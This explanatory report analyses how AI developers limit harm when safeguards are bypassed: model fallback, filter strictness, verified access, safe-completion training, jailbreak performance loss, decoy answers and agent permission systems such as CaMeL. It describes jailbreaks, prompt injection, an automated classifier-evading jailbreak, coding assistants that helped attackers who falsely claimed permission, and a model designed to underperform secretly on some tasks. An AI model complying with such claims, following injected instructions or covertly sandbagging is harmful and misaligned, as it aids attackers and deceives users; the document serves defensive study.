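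Anthropic's apps rerun the blocked request on the Opus model in the same conversation. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels which model answered. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may trigger another block because the flagged text is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation instead. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too.

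Developers who reach the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to request fallback on every call, as *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains. Without fallback, a blocked call returns the ordinary success code, but with "refusal" as the reason for stopping and usually a category such as cyber or biology. With fallback, the response names the model that answered and marks where the switch happened. Later turns go straight to the fallback model without this mark, so only the usage record reliably shows which model produced each answer. Bricken and colleagues warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own calls and can omit the fallback request.

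In this design, if a classifier blocks an answer partway through, the user keeps the text already sent and the fallback model continues from there, so a late block still reveals part of the stronger model's answer. If an application runs several agents at once, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to the weaker model, and the others stay on Fable.

### Why a stricter filter is easier to accept with fallback

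The limits of fallback are clearer in a formula. If m is the filter's miss rate,

expected harm from a dangerous request = m × (harm if the main model gets it) + (1 − m) × (harm if the fallback model gets it)

A weaker fallback model reduces only the second term, because the main model still gets every request that the filter misses.

The second term may be small anyway. Mowshowitz notes that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same conditions as before, so an attacker whose request falls back to it gets nothing they couldn't have gotten by asking Opus directly. A model that users could reach only through fallback might give attackers something new, so the developer would have to assess it as a new release.

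Fallback can reduce the first term indirectly by making a stricter filter tolerable. Suppose a lenient filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and flags 1% of harmless ones, while a strict filter misses 0.1% and flags 5%. Suppose also that a harmless user loses 100 units of value from a refusal and 20 from a weaker answer.

| Design | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests flagged, per 1,000 | Cost to harmless users |
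|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient filter, refusals | 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Strict filter, refusals | 0.1% | 50 | 5,000 |
| Strict filter, fallback | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 |

With fallback, the strict filter is no worse for harmless users than the lenient one was with refusals, and it misses a tenth as many dangerous requests. This result depends on how good the weaker model's answers are. Someone who wants a symptom explained may lose almost nothing, but a researcher who needs the stronger model to design a molecule may lose nearly as much as from a refusal.

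A visible switch tells attackers that the filter has caught them, which helps them adjust their next attempt. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The charge makes each attempt slightly more expensive, but honest users also pay it when the filter blocks them by mistake. Anthropic therefore charges for blocked requests only in the subjects with the fewest false positives, which do not include cybersecurity.

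### How often Fable fell back

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely between users. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks, found that Fable refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to Opus. A biologist with fallback switched on got most answers from Opus, though a programmer might never notice the filter. Anthropic charged Opus's rates for those answers, so the main loss was in quality.

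Anthropic had blocked nearly all biology on purpose, because harmless and harmful research can look alike. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules for what the classifier should block, consulting experts, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable could then help with lab results, symptoms and clinical tasks, but virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5.

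Fallback also confused independent testing. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark, so a score listed there for Fable would have been Opus 4.8's. The rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and about 8% on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. These rates are higher than Anthropic's 5% partly because benchmarks contain more advanced science than ordinary use does.

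The way evaluators counted fallbacks could change a score substantially. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 93.18% with fallback and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, had therefore correctly answered about 38% of the questions. The first score reflects the performance a customer with fallback receives. Neither score reflects what an attacker would have after a bypass, so judging that harm requires results for the main model with its filters off.

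### Why the model can't check permission

Some people who trigger a cyber filter have good reasons for their requests. A penetration tester breaks into a client's systems, with the client's permission, to find weaknesses, and needs much the same help as a criminal. Having the model ask whether the user has permission is not a reliable check, because a criminal can lie.

*Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini had left on attackers' computers. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence team, collected the logs. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied, whichever model it was. The team found no sophisticated disguises. One attacker whose model did refuse switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

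The logs came from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, so they don't measure how often such claims work in general. A more suspicious model would not solve the problem, because if an honest tester and a criminal type the same words, a model that has only those words can't help one more often than the other. Biasini told IT Brew, in *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, that he found it hard to see how to support legitimate testers while keeping criminals out.

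Later requests can provide better evidence, but it may come too late. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes over 1,000 sessions that the research group OALABS recovered from a server. The attacker usually claimed to be doing authorised testing or security research. Most of the blocks came after he had stolen data and asked how to make money from it, which a real tester wouldn't need to know.

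The operator therefore has to establish permission outside the conversation, in a record the user can't change by typing. An account record might name a verified security company and the systems its clients have allowed it to test. The software would check this record, so a false claim in the prompt would have no effect.

### What verified access requires

According to Shivam, OpenAI controls access to Daybreak through identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Attestations do not prevent misuse, but they make it easier to hold a user responsible. Anthropic has separate Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs that organisations apply to.

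Applying to access programmes takes time, and the programmes can lag behind model releases. Anthropic said in June that some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks, but in August Fable was still unusable for professional biology research outside such programmes. Anthropic's Life Sciences programme now gives verified organisations access to its most capable models. Anthropic's help page for Opus listed Opus 5.5 as unavailable through the Cyber Verification Program, so verified testers had to use the older Opus 5.

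Delays are most serious in an emergency. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that staff responding to the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had been unable to use frontier models. He thought Daybreak Blue would fix this, but it can do so only for organisations that get approval before an attack.

Monitoring also reduces privacy. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applied to both general and verified users of Fable. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* notes that paying users of earlier models could opt out of retention, as regulated industries need to. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that safety monitoring had moved close to being potentially visible to the government. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its reasoning tests secret, declined to run its verified evaluation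 of Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over the questions.

Anthropic has since developed a partial remedy, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on prompts and answers that stay in the customer's own systems, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The feature is in private testing, and eligible customers can use the models without retention until they adopt it. The 30-day retention rule still applies to other customers.

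Verification also fails if someone steals a verified account. The attacker in the OALABS logs ran a copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer, and his files contained other stolen copies. OALABS did not report that any of these copies had special access, but one from a verified security company would be worth more to a thief. OpenAI announced that individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware security keys from September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. Users must have the physical key to log in, so a stolen password is not enough.

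By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from approved networks. This would probably have stopped the attacker in the OALABS logs, who ran his stolen copy on a third party's server. It wouldn't stop someone who had taken over a computer inside an approved network, or an employee who misused their own access. To detect these cases, OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, but the check can miss some of them.

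### The November 2026 releases

Anthropic kept the shared-weights design when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes them as the same underlying model. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust as before. If so, the change helped harmless users a good deal without making the safeguards easier to bypass, but the harm from a complete bypass rose with the model's capability.

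Mythos 5.2 also reached more people, because enterprise customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks repairs. This restricts access by task instead of by identity. The restriction is partial, because a list of vulnerabilities in someone else's code is also useful to an attacker.

In one area Anthropic did limit the weights themselves. During training it held back gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models, and left performance on them roughly level with Opus 5.5. A bypass can't unlock these gains because the model doesn't have them. The limit also applies to Mythos 5.2's verified users, since they use the same weights. Removable modules might avoid limiting those users, but researchers have tested them only on much smaller models.

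OpenAI's tiers changed more. On 17 November, twelve days after restricting GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reports that both went on open sale with cyber capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's. Both meet the Critical threshold, and Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as calling them its most capable released models for cybersecurity tasks.

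The models on open sale still have filters and refusal training, so they don't give exploits to anyone who asks. But if their capabilities are comparable to those OpenAI had reserved for vetted teams, these safeguards are now nearly all that keeps the public from using them. OpenAI found that the new models were easier to jailbreak than earlier ones, and it adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem.

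Some security researchers have the opposite complaint. They say the limits on Daybreak Blue leave defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. This objection is weaker the further open models trail the restricted ones, because vetting then gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have similar help. Vetting mostly inconveniences defenders if the open models are close behind.

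## How the model should answer a request the filter has missed

Any model a user reaches has to respond to the dangerous requests that the filter misses. It usually can't identify them, because a disguise that works on the filter often works on the model too, and most requests that look innocent are innocent. The model therefore needs to answer in a way that does little harm if the user is malicious and still helps if the user is not, which is much more likely.

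### Four ways to answer one question

The OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) discusses a user who asks how to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away, including the battery type, wire length, current and chance of a misfire. Suppose this user runs licensed firework displays.

The model could refuse. An attacker who asked the same question would get nothing, but neither does the display operator.

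The model could answer in general terms and leave out details that someone could act on directly. If asked how to set off an igniter with a battery, for example, it would explain that the battery has to send enough current through the wire to heat the igniter, and that igniter manufacturers publish the current required, but it would give no figures.

The model could also answer the safe part of the question fully and decline the rest. The operator can use the relevant safety standards, the licensing rules and a list of questions for the supplier, but these would barely help an attacker.

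Finally, the model could deliberately give wrong figures that look right. An attacker would lose some time and then discover the problem at the first test. The operator might trust the figures and walk towards a charge that has failed to fire, so a convincing wrong answer can be more dangerous for an honest user than no answer.

OpenAI's o3, which had undergone refusal training, answered this question with full figures but refused a slightly blunter version that asked for the same information. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with a newer method, declined to give figures but referred the user to the safety standards and the manufacturer's data. It also offered to draft a checklist for the supplier and a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. OpenAI chose this example to show off its method, but it illustrates a real weakness of refusal training, which is that the decision to refuse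 depends heavily on wording that the attacker chooses.

### Safe-completion training

Refusal training rewards a model for correctly deciding whether to comply with a request. A newer method, which OpenAI calls safe-completion training, rewards it for giving an answer that is both safe and helpful.

OpenAI first had to change its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required models to refuse any request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, or any request that closely resembled one. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a procedure to follow. If a user states an intention to do harm, the model should still refuse, even when the policy would otherwise allow the information.

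In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards the unsafe answers. The model being trained learns from the remaining examples without seeing the policy in the prompt, so it must learn to apply the policy from memory. The examples teach it to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

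The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and training maximises

reward = helpfulness × safety

A severe violation of the policy scores 0 for safety, a minor one scores somewhere in between, and full compliance scores 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose the reward models gave these scores to possible answers to the firework question:

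| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the figures | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with a supplier checklist | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores instead of adding them, a very helpful answer can't make up for a severe violation. But the last row shows that a model can still score higher by breaking the policy slightly when this makes the answer more helpful. The method may therefore lead to fewer serious violations but more minor ones, which is reasonable if the aim is to limit the harm from each failure.

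### Milder failures

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a controlled experiment, for which they trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in the safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. They tested all four models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, sampling four answers to each. A reasoning model graded the answers.

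In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on harmless and malicious prompts about the same. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts, it rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4, because warnings and alternatives replaced bare refusals. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

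The results on severity matter most after a bypass, because they measure how harmful an answer is once the model has failed to respond safely. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking was also unsafe less often than o3, so extra trivial violations can't explain its lower share of serious ones. However, some of the improvement may come from GPT-5 being a better model in general.

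Human reviewers provide a useful check, because they judged 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

The share of all answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled experiment and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. The controlled experiment is the best evidence that the training itself makes serious failures rarer.

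These tests used prompts from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, so they don't show how well the training holds up against someone trying to defeat it. Safe-completion training, like refusal training, leaves the model's capabilities intact, so a jailbreak that overrides it could still get a full answer. It should work somewhat better than refusal training against disguised requests, because the detail that makes an answer useful to an attacker is visible in the answer, however innocent the request looks. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often start with a general discussion and then push for specifics. A series of individually acceptable answers could add up to a procedure, and a reward that scores one answer at a time does little to train the model to catch this.

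Later research has not settled on replacing refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does not change when the model refuses, but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal. This should make mistaken refusals less frustrating, but it would do little about a disguised request that does not trigger a refusal.

### The jailbreak tax

Some bypasses limit their own harm, because the model's answers get worse when it is jailbroken. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and defined it as

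jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken model's accuracy counts only the questions it answers, so the jailbreak tax measures the quality of those answers, not how often the jailbreak works.

The quality of bomb instructions is hard to measure safely, so Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions with known answers, then jailbroke the models. They used instructions or fine-tuning to make Meta's Llama 3.1 models refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drugs, so that the model's safety training led it to refuse. They also reworded the problems to be about unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange wording alone wasn't causing the jailbroken model's mistakes.

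In tests of eight kinds of jailbreak, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of primary-school maths problems, and the most damaging jailbreak lowered its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The largest loss for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. Jailbreaks that worked equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts. Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, which suggested that this loss might protect future models too.

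A year later, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite, with stronger models losing much less. Many of their jailbreaks hid the request in code. When they examined the answers, they found that weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the question. Opus 4.5, for example, could decode questions that Haiku 4.5 could not. They also tried ten ways of asking each question and counted only the best result, as a persistent attacker would. The largest losses in the earlier study came from jailbreaks in which a second model rewrote the request, so the two studies don't contradict each other as directly as they seem to.

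A skilled attacker would probably lose even less performance than the 7.7% average measured for Opus 4.6, because an attacker can choose a jailbreak that does little damage. The strongest jailbreak in the study, which an automated search found by testing prompts against Anthropic's classifiers, lowered Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. It got 92–100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the classifier, depending on the model. Versions that were better at evading the classifier did no more damage to the answers, so a stricter classifier wouldn't necessarily force attackers to accept worse answers.

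The performance a model loses when jailbroken should also be compared with how quickly models improve. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 scored higher on average when jailbroken than the older Sonnet 4.5 did normally. An attacker who jailbreaks a new model may therefore still get better help than any user got from last year's model.

Jailbreaks still reduce performance on some tasks. Averaged across models, the loss was 21.8% on graduate-level science questions that need a lot of reasoning and 12.0% on biology questions that mostly need recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse lost an average of 40%. Long attacks may therefore be harder to carry out through a jailbreak than results on short questions suggest, although the agentic test was small and used only some of the jailbreaks.

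Zhu and colleagues studied models from one company using harmless biology questions, and most of their jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to other deployments. A designer could reasonably rely on a performance loss measured for a particular model, jailbreak and task, but nobody can measure the loss from a jailbreak that hasn't been found yet. It is safer to assume that a jailbroken model performs about as well as it normally does.

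### Decoy answers

If jailbreaks don't reliably make a model's answers worse, a developer could make them worse on purpose. Computer security has long used this kind of deception. *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020), a survey, describes honeywords, fake passwords stored alongside each user's real one. A thief who steals the password file and tries a fake password reveals the theft. Honest users know their own passwords, so they rarely set off a false alarm.

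*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to automated jailbreaks that keep revising a prompt until it works. An ordinary refusal signals to the attacker's program that it has to try again. The paper's system, ProAct, instead returns a harmless answer that looks like a successful jailbreak, so that the program stops. ProAct first checks whether the model has refused. If so, a second model writes a fake answer from a short summary of the request, and a third sends the fake back for revision if it isn't convincing.

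In tests with four attack methods on six models, ProAct lowered the attack success rate by up to 94 percentage points. But the strongest attack, which works over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 78% of the time against one small model on one set of prompts, down from 97%. ProAct worked much better with an output filter, and the same attack then succeeded at most 2% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini.

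Decoys make a bypass harder to find, but they don't limit the harm once an attacker has found one. ProAct acts only when the model refuses or another detector flags the request, so a request that gets past both receives the real answer. A person who tries to use a decoy will also discover that it is worthless, and a better attack program might check its results. *HoneyTrap* (2026) instead uses long, vague answers that suggest a breakthrough is close, to keep the attacker busy. An attacker who can recognise useful information will discover that these are worthless too.

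Decoys are also worse for honest users than honeywords are. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, and with decoys the user gets a fake answer instead of an honest refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct doesn't reduce usefulness, but they measured this with a general instruction-following test, which contains few requests that a model would wrongly refuse.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

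Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the 319-page system card, the safety document published with the model, Anthropic disclosed that Fable would give less effective help with frontier AI development without telling the user. The card's examples were building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and specialised AI chips.

Flagged requests about biology or hacking visibly fell back to another model, but these requests stayed with Fable. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the original wording, which named three methods. Anthropic could alter the prompt before it reached the model. It could also use steering vectors, which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters. Anthropic expected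 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic was worried about speeding up competitors whose models might pose similar risks without comparable safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) notes that the terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also stop the developers most willing to break those terms. Mowshowitz considered the restriction legitimate even if the motive was partly commercial, but called hiding it a serious mistake.

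Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports several complaints. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to the underhand way he was losing access to a leading model. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the restriction would hold back AI research on diseases such as cancer.

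Within two days, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in biology and cybersecurity. In a second post, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

### Whether to tell the user

In the statement Willison reproduces, Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limits. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the notice stops appearing, so the developer has to take time to make it robust. If the safeguard is hidden, attackers can't easily tell which attempts have worked. The developer can therefore target it more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false positives. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

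This is an advantage, but it may have been small here because the system card had publicly disclosed that the limits existed. AI developers are also unusually well placed to detect them, since they can give the model tasks whose results they already know and compare its work with that of other models.

The strongest objection is that a hidden limit deceives the user. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points out that Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, says Claude should be open about any failure to help as well as it can. The constitution specifically warns against "deceptively sandbagging", or secretly underperforming. Anthropic trained the model towards this standard, then built a system around it that did the opposite. Forethought also worries that a company could use the technique, perhaps under government pressure, to make a model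 less honest or less impartial on certain topics or with certain people, and that outsiders would find this very hard to discover.

False positives are also more harmful when users can't see them. A researcher who receives a notice can switch to another tool. Without a notice, a researcher comparing two training methods might conclude that the better method doesn't work, when the model had simply written poor code for it. Engadget reports that users also worried that they had paid for weakened answers.

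Suppose a hidden filter wrongly flags 10 users, who each lose 500 units of value by relying on bad work, while a visible filter wrongly flags 50, who each lose 20 by switching tools. Honest users lose 5,000 units in total with the hidden filter and 1,000 with the visible one. The hidden filter would break even only if it wrongly flagged 2 users, 1/25 as many as the visible one. It would also be harder to improve, because users who don't know they have been flagged can't complain. For the same reason, nobody outside Anthropic could check its claim that there were very few false positives.

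Degrading a model in a controlled way may be difficult too. Anthropic reports in its system card that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The released version did not increase the signs of distress. But a developer who weakens a model on purpose needs to know how the weakened model fails, especially if it is running code or managing files.

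A classifier triggered these limits whether they were hidden or visible, so switching to a visible fallback did not change the harm from a bypass that the classifier missed. The limits that Anthropic later trained into Fable 5.2 did not need to be secret, because knowing about them does not help an attacker get around them.

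## Limiting what a bypassed model can do with tools

A chatbot that only writes text needs a person to carry out any harm it describes, but an agent, meaning a model that can use tools, can do the harm itself. It may be able to send messages, change files, run programs and spend money, often under its user's login and faster than anyone could check. The harm it can do once its filter is bypassed therefore depends on what the tools allow as well as on what the model knows.

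Tools also expose the model to attackers other than the user. An agent reads emails, web pages and documents by strangers, any of whom can hide instructions in the text for the model to follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The user is usually the victim of such an attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Most designs against it trust the user's request and distrust everything else the agent reads, so they protect an honest user much better than they restrain a malicious one. Restraining a malicious user requires limits that the operator sets and the user can't change.

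### Why ordinary software should enforce the limits

Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions is not enough, because the model can't tell from the text alone who wrote a document. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) uses this to prove that no fixed rule based only on the text can guarantee safety. If the finance director and an outsider write identical requests to pay an invoice, the rule has to treat them alike. The operator must therefore keep a record, outside the model, of who wrote each document.

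Ordinary software can also enforce a limit without interpreting any text. When a model uses a tool, it produces a request, such as a message and an address to send it to, and a separate program carries out the request. If that program has no function for deleting files, no wording can make it delete one. If it only sends messages to addresses on an approved list, an attacker who persuades the model to use another address would still have to change the list or find a flaw in the program.

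But permissions can't replace the model's judgement. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also show that when two actions are permitted, the permissions alone can't determine which one the user wanted. For example, an agent allowed to pay either of two suppliers can still pay the wrong one.

### Setting the permissions

The designer starts by listing every tool the agent can use and all the data it can read, including anything a tool can do that the task doesn't require. A tool that runs arbitrary commands can do the work of hundreds of separate tools. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection, tested two software controls adapted for agents that work through such commands. Neither clearly reduced successful attacks. One of them, a least-privilege system called Progent, lowered task performance by 64–75% on three of the four models measured.

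Progent did much better in *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), where agents had separate tools for jobs such as sending a payment or reading a file. It lowered the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, and in the main tests attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time for any type of task, even when the attacker adapted to the defence. The two studies differ in other ways, but a likely explanation is that a permission system can do little to restrict an agent whose one tool does almost everything.

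Next, the designer grants only the access the task needs, following Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege. An agent that summarises sales figures may need to read only one table in a database, but an agent that uses its user's login gets far more access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. Giving the agent its own account, with only the permissions its job requires, avoids this problem.

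The designer then separates reading untrusted text from taking consequential actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes making it impossible for untrusted text that an agent has taken in to trigger an action that could do damage.

Some actions remain dangerous when repeated many times, so the designer caps spending and volume. Suppose an agent that orders office supplies may spend up to £100 per order. An attacker who hijacks it could spend £5,000 by placing 50 orders. A daily cap of £300 would limit the loss to £900 if nobody notices for three days. The software has to count spending across the whole account, or an attacker could get around the cap by starting new sessions.

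The software should ask the user to confirm any irreversible step. It should display the actual recipient, amount and text from the tool request, because a hijacked model could describe the action misleadingly. Designers can also make more steps reversible, for example by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes or moving deleted files to a recycle bin, so that fewer need confirmation.

Finally, the designer decides when the agent should switch to read-only access. If a monitor detects odd behaviour, the software can withdraw every tool that changes anything and leave the agent able to read and answer. Users keep part of the service, so the operator can do this even on weak evidence. But the switch depends on the monitor, so it does nothing about an attack that the monitor misses.

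The switch is safer when its trigger is an event that software can recognise without making a judgement. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that starts with internet access but no private data. When the agent moves on to internal systems, the software disables its ability to communicate, and the switch is one-way. This happens whether or not any web page looked suspicious, so it is an always-on limit.

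Read-only access can still leak data if it includes the live web. Fetching a page sends a request to whoever runs the site, and the request can contain private information. A strict read-only mode therefore has to block outside requests as well.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system for keeping untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs the agent's plan and calls the tools (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026).

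Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a team's messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. A planning model reads this request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

1. Read the team's messages.
2. Extract Bob's address from them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

The planning model writes the whole program without reading the messages. The interpreter then fetches them and passes them to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model extracts an address, which the interpreter stores as a variable. If a message contains an instruction to forward the team's files to a stranger, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return the wrong value and can't add a step to the program.

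A wrong value can still do harm, since a malicious message might cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. CaMeL therefore tags every value with the sources it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. A policy might require that a recipient's address come from the user or the company directory, which would block the address taken from the messages. Another might block emails that would send private data to anyone who isn't authorised to read it. The policy also takes into account the data a value was derived from, so a summary of a confidential file can't be sent more freely than the file itself.

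The policy about recipients would also block the harmless version of this request, where the messages contain Bob's real address. An operator has to decide whether such tasks are worth the risk. Separating plans from data helps very little against a malicious user, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and will plan whatever the user asks for. The tools and policies still limit what that plan can do.

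CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call, so a plan that was bound to fail may run for a long time before it is stopped. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it starts. This check can also enforce rules about sequences of actions, such as requiring an agent that opens a security incident to eventually close it.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt propose a different use of the record of sources. Their system permits an action only if everyone whose information influenced it has permission to take it. Suppose Ava asks an agent to update a customer record using a report by Ben. The update goes ahead only if both may edit the record. An anonymous spammer has no permissions, so the system would refuse any action that the spam influenced. This rule needs no separate policy for each task, but it could block a lot of useful work with outsiders.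 The researchers make no claims about how many tasks it would allow, and their benchmark runs covered only reading, so there is little evidence about how it performs when agents act.

### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 harmless tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel services, and 35 goals for an attacker who plants text in those services. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in its original evaluation and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

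In later tests, CaMeL still protected against attacks but often reduced task completion much more than first reported. In *AgentSys* (2026), no attack succeeded against CaMeL running on GPT-4o-mini, but it completed only 30% of the harmless tasks, less than half as many as the unprotected agent. *AgentSys* presents a rival system, so the researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. However, Ma and colleagues also found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall and reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

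CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates to several others. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to fix its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one, but CaMeL can follow only the branches it planned for.

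Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, where it reduced the average success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded against unprotected Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL had little left to prevent. However, these attacks were fixed. In Ma and colleagues' tests, a filter called PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let 28% through once the attacker adapted. CaMeL's main advantage for a strong model is that it separates plans from data, which doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

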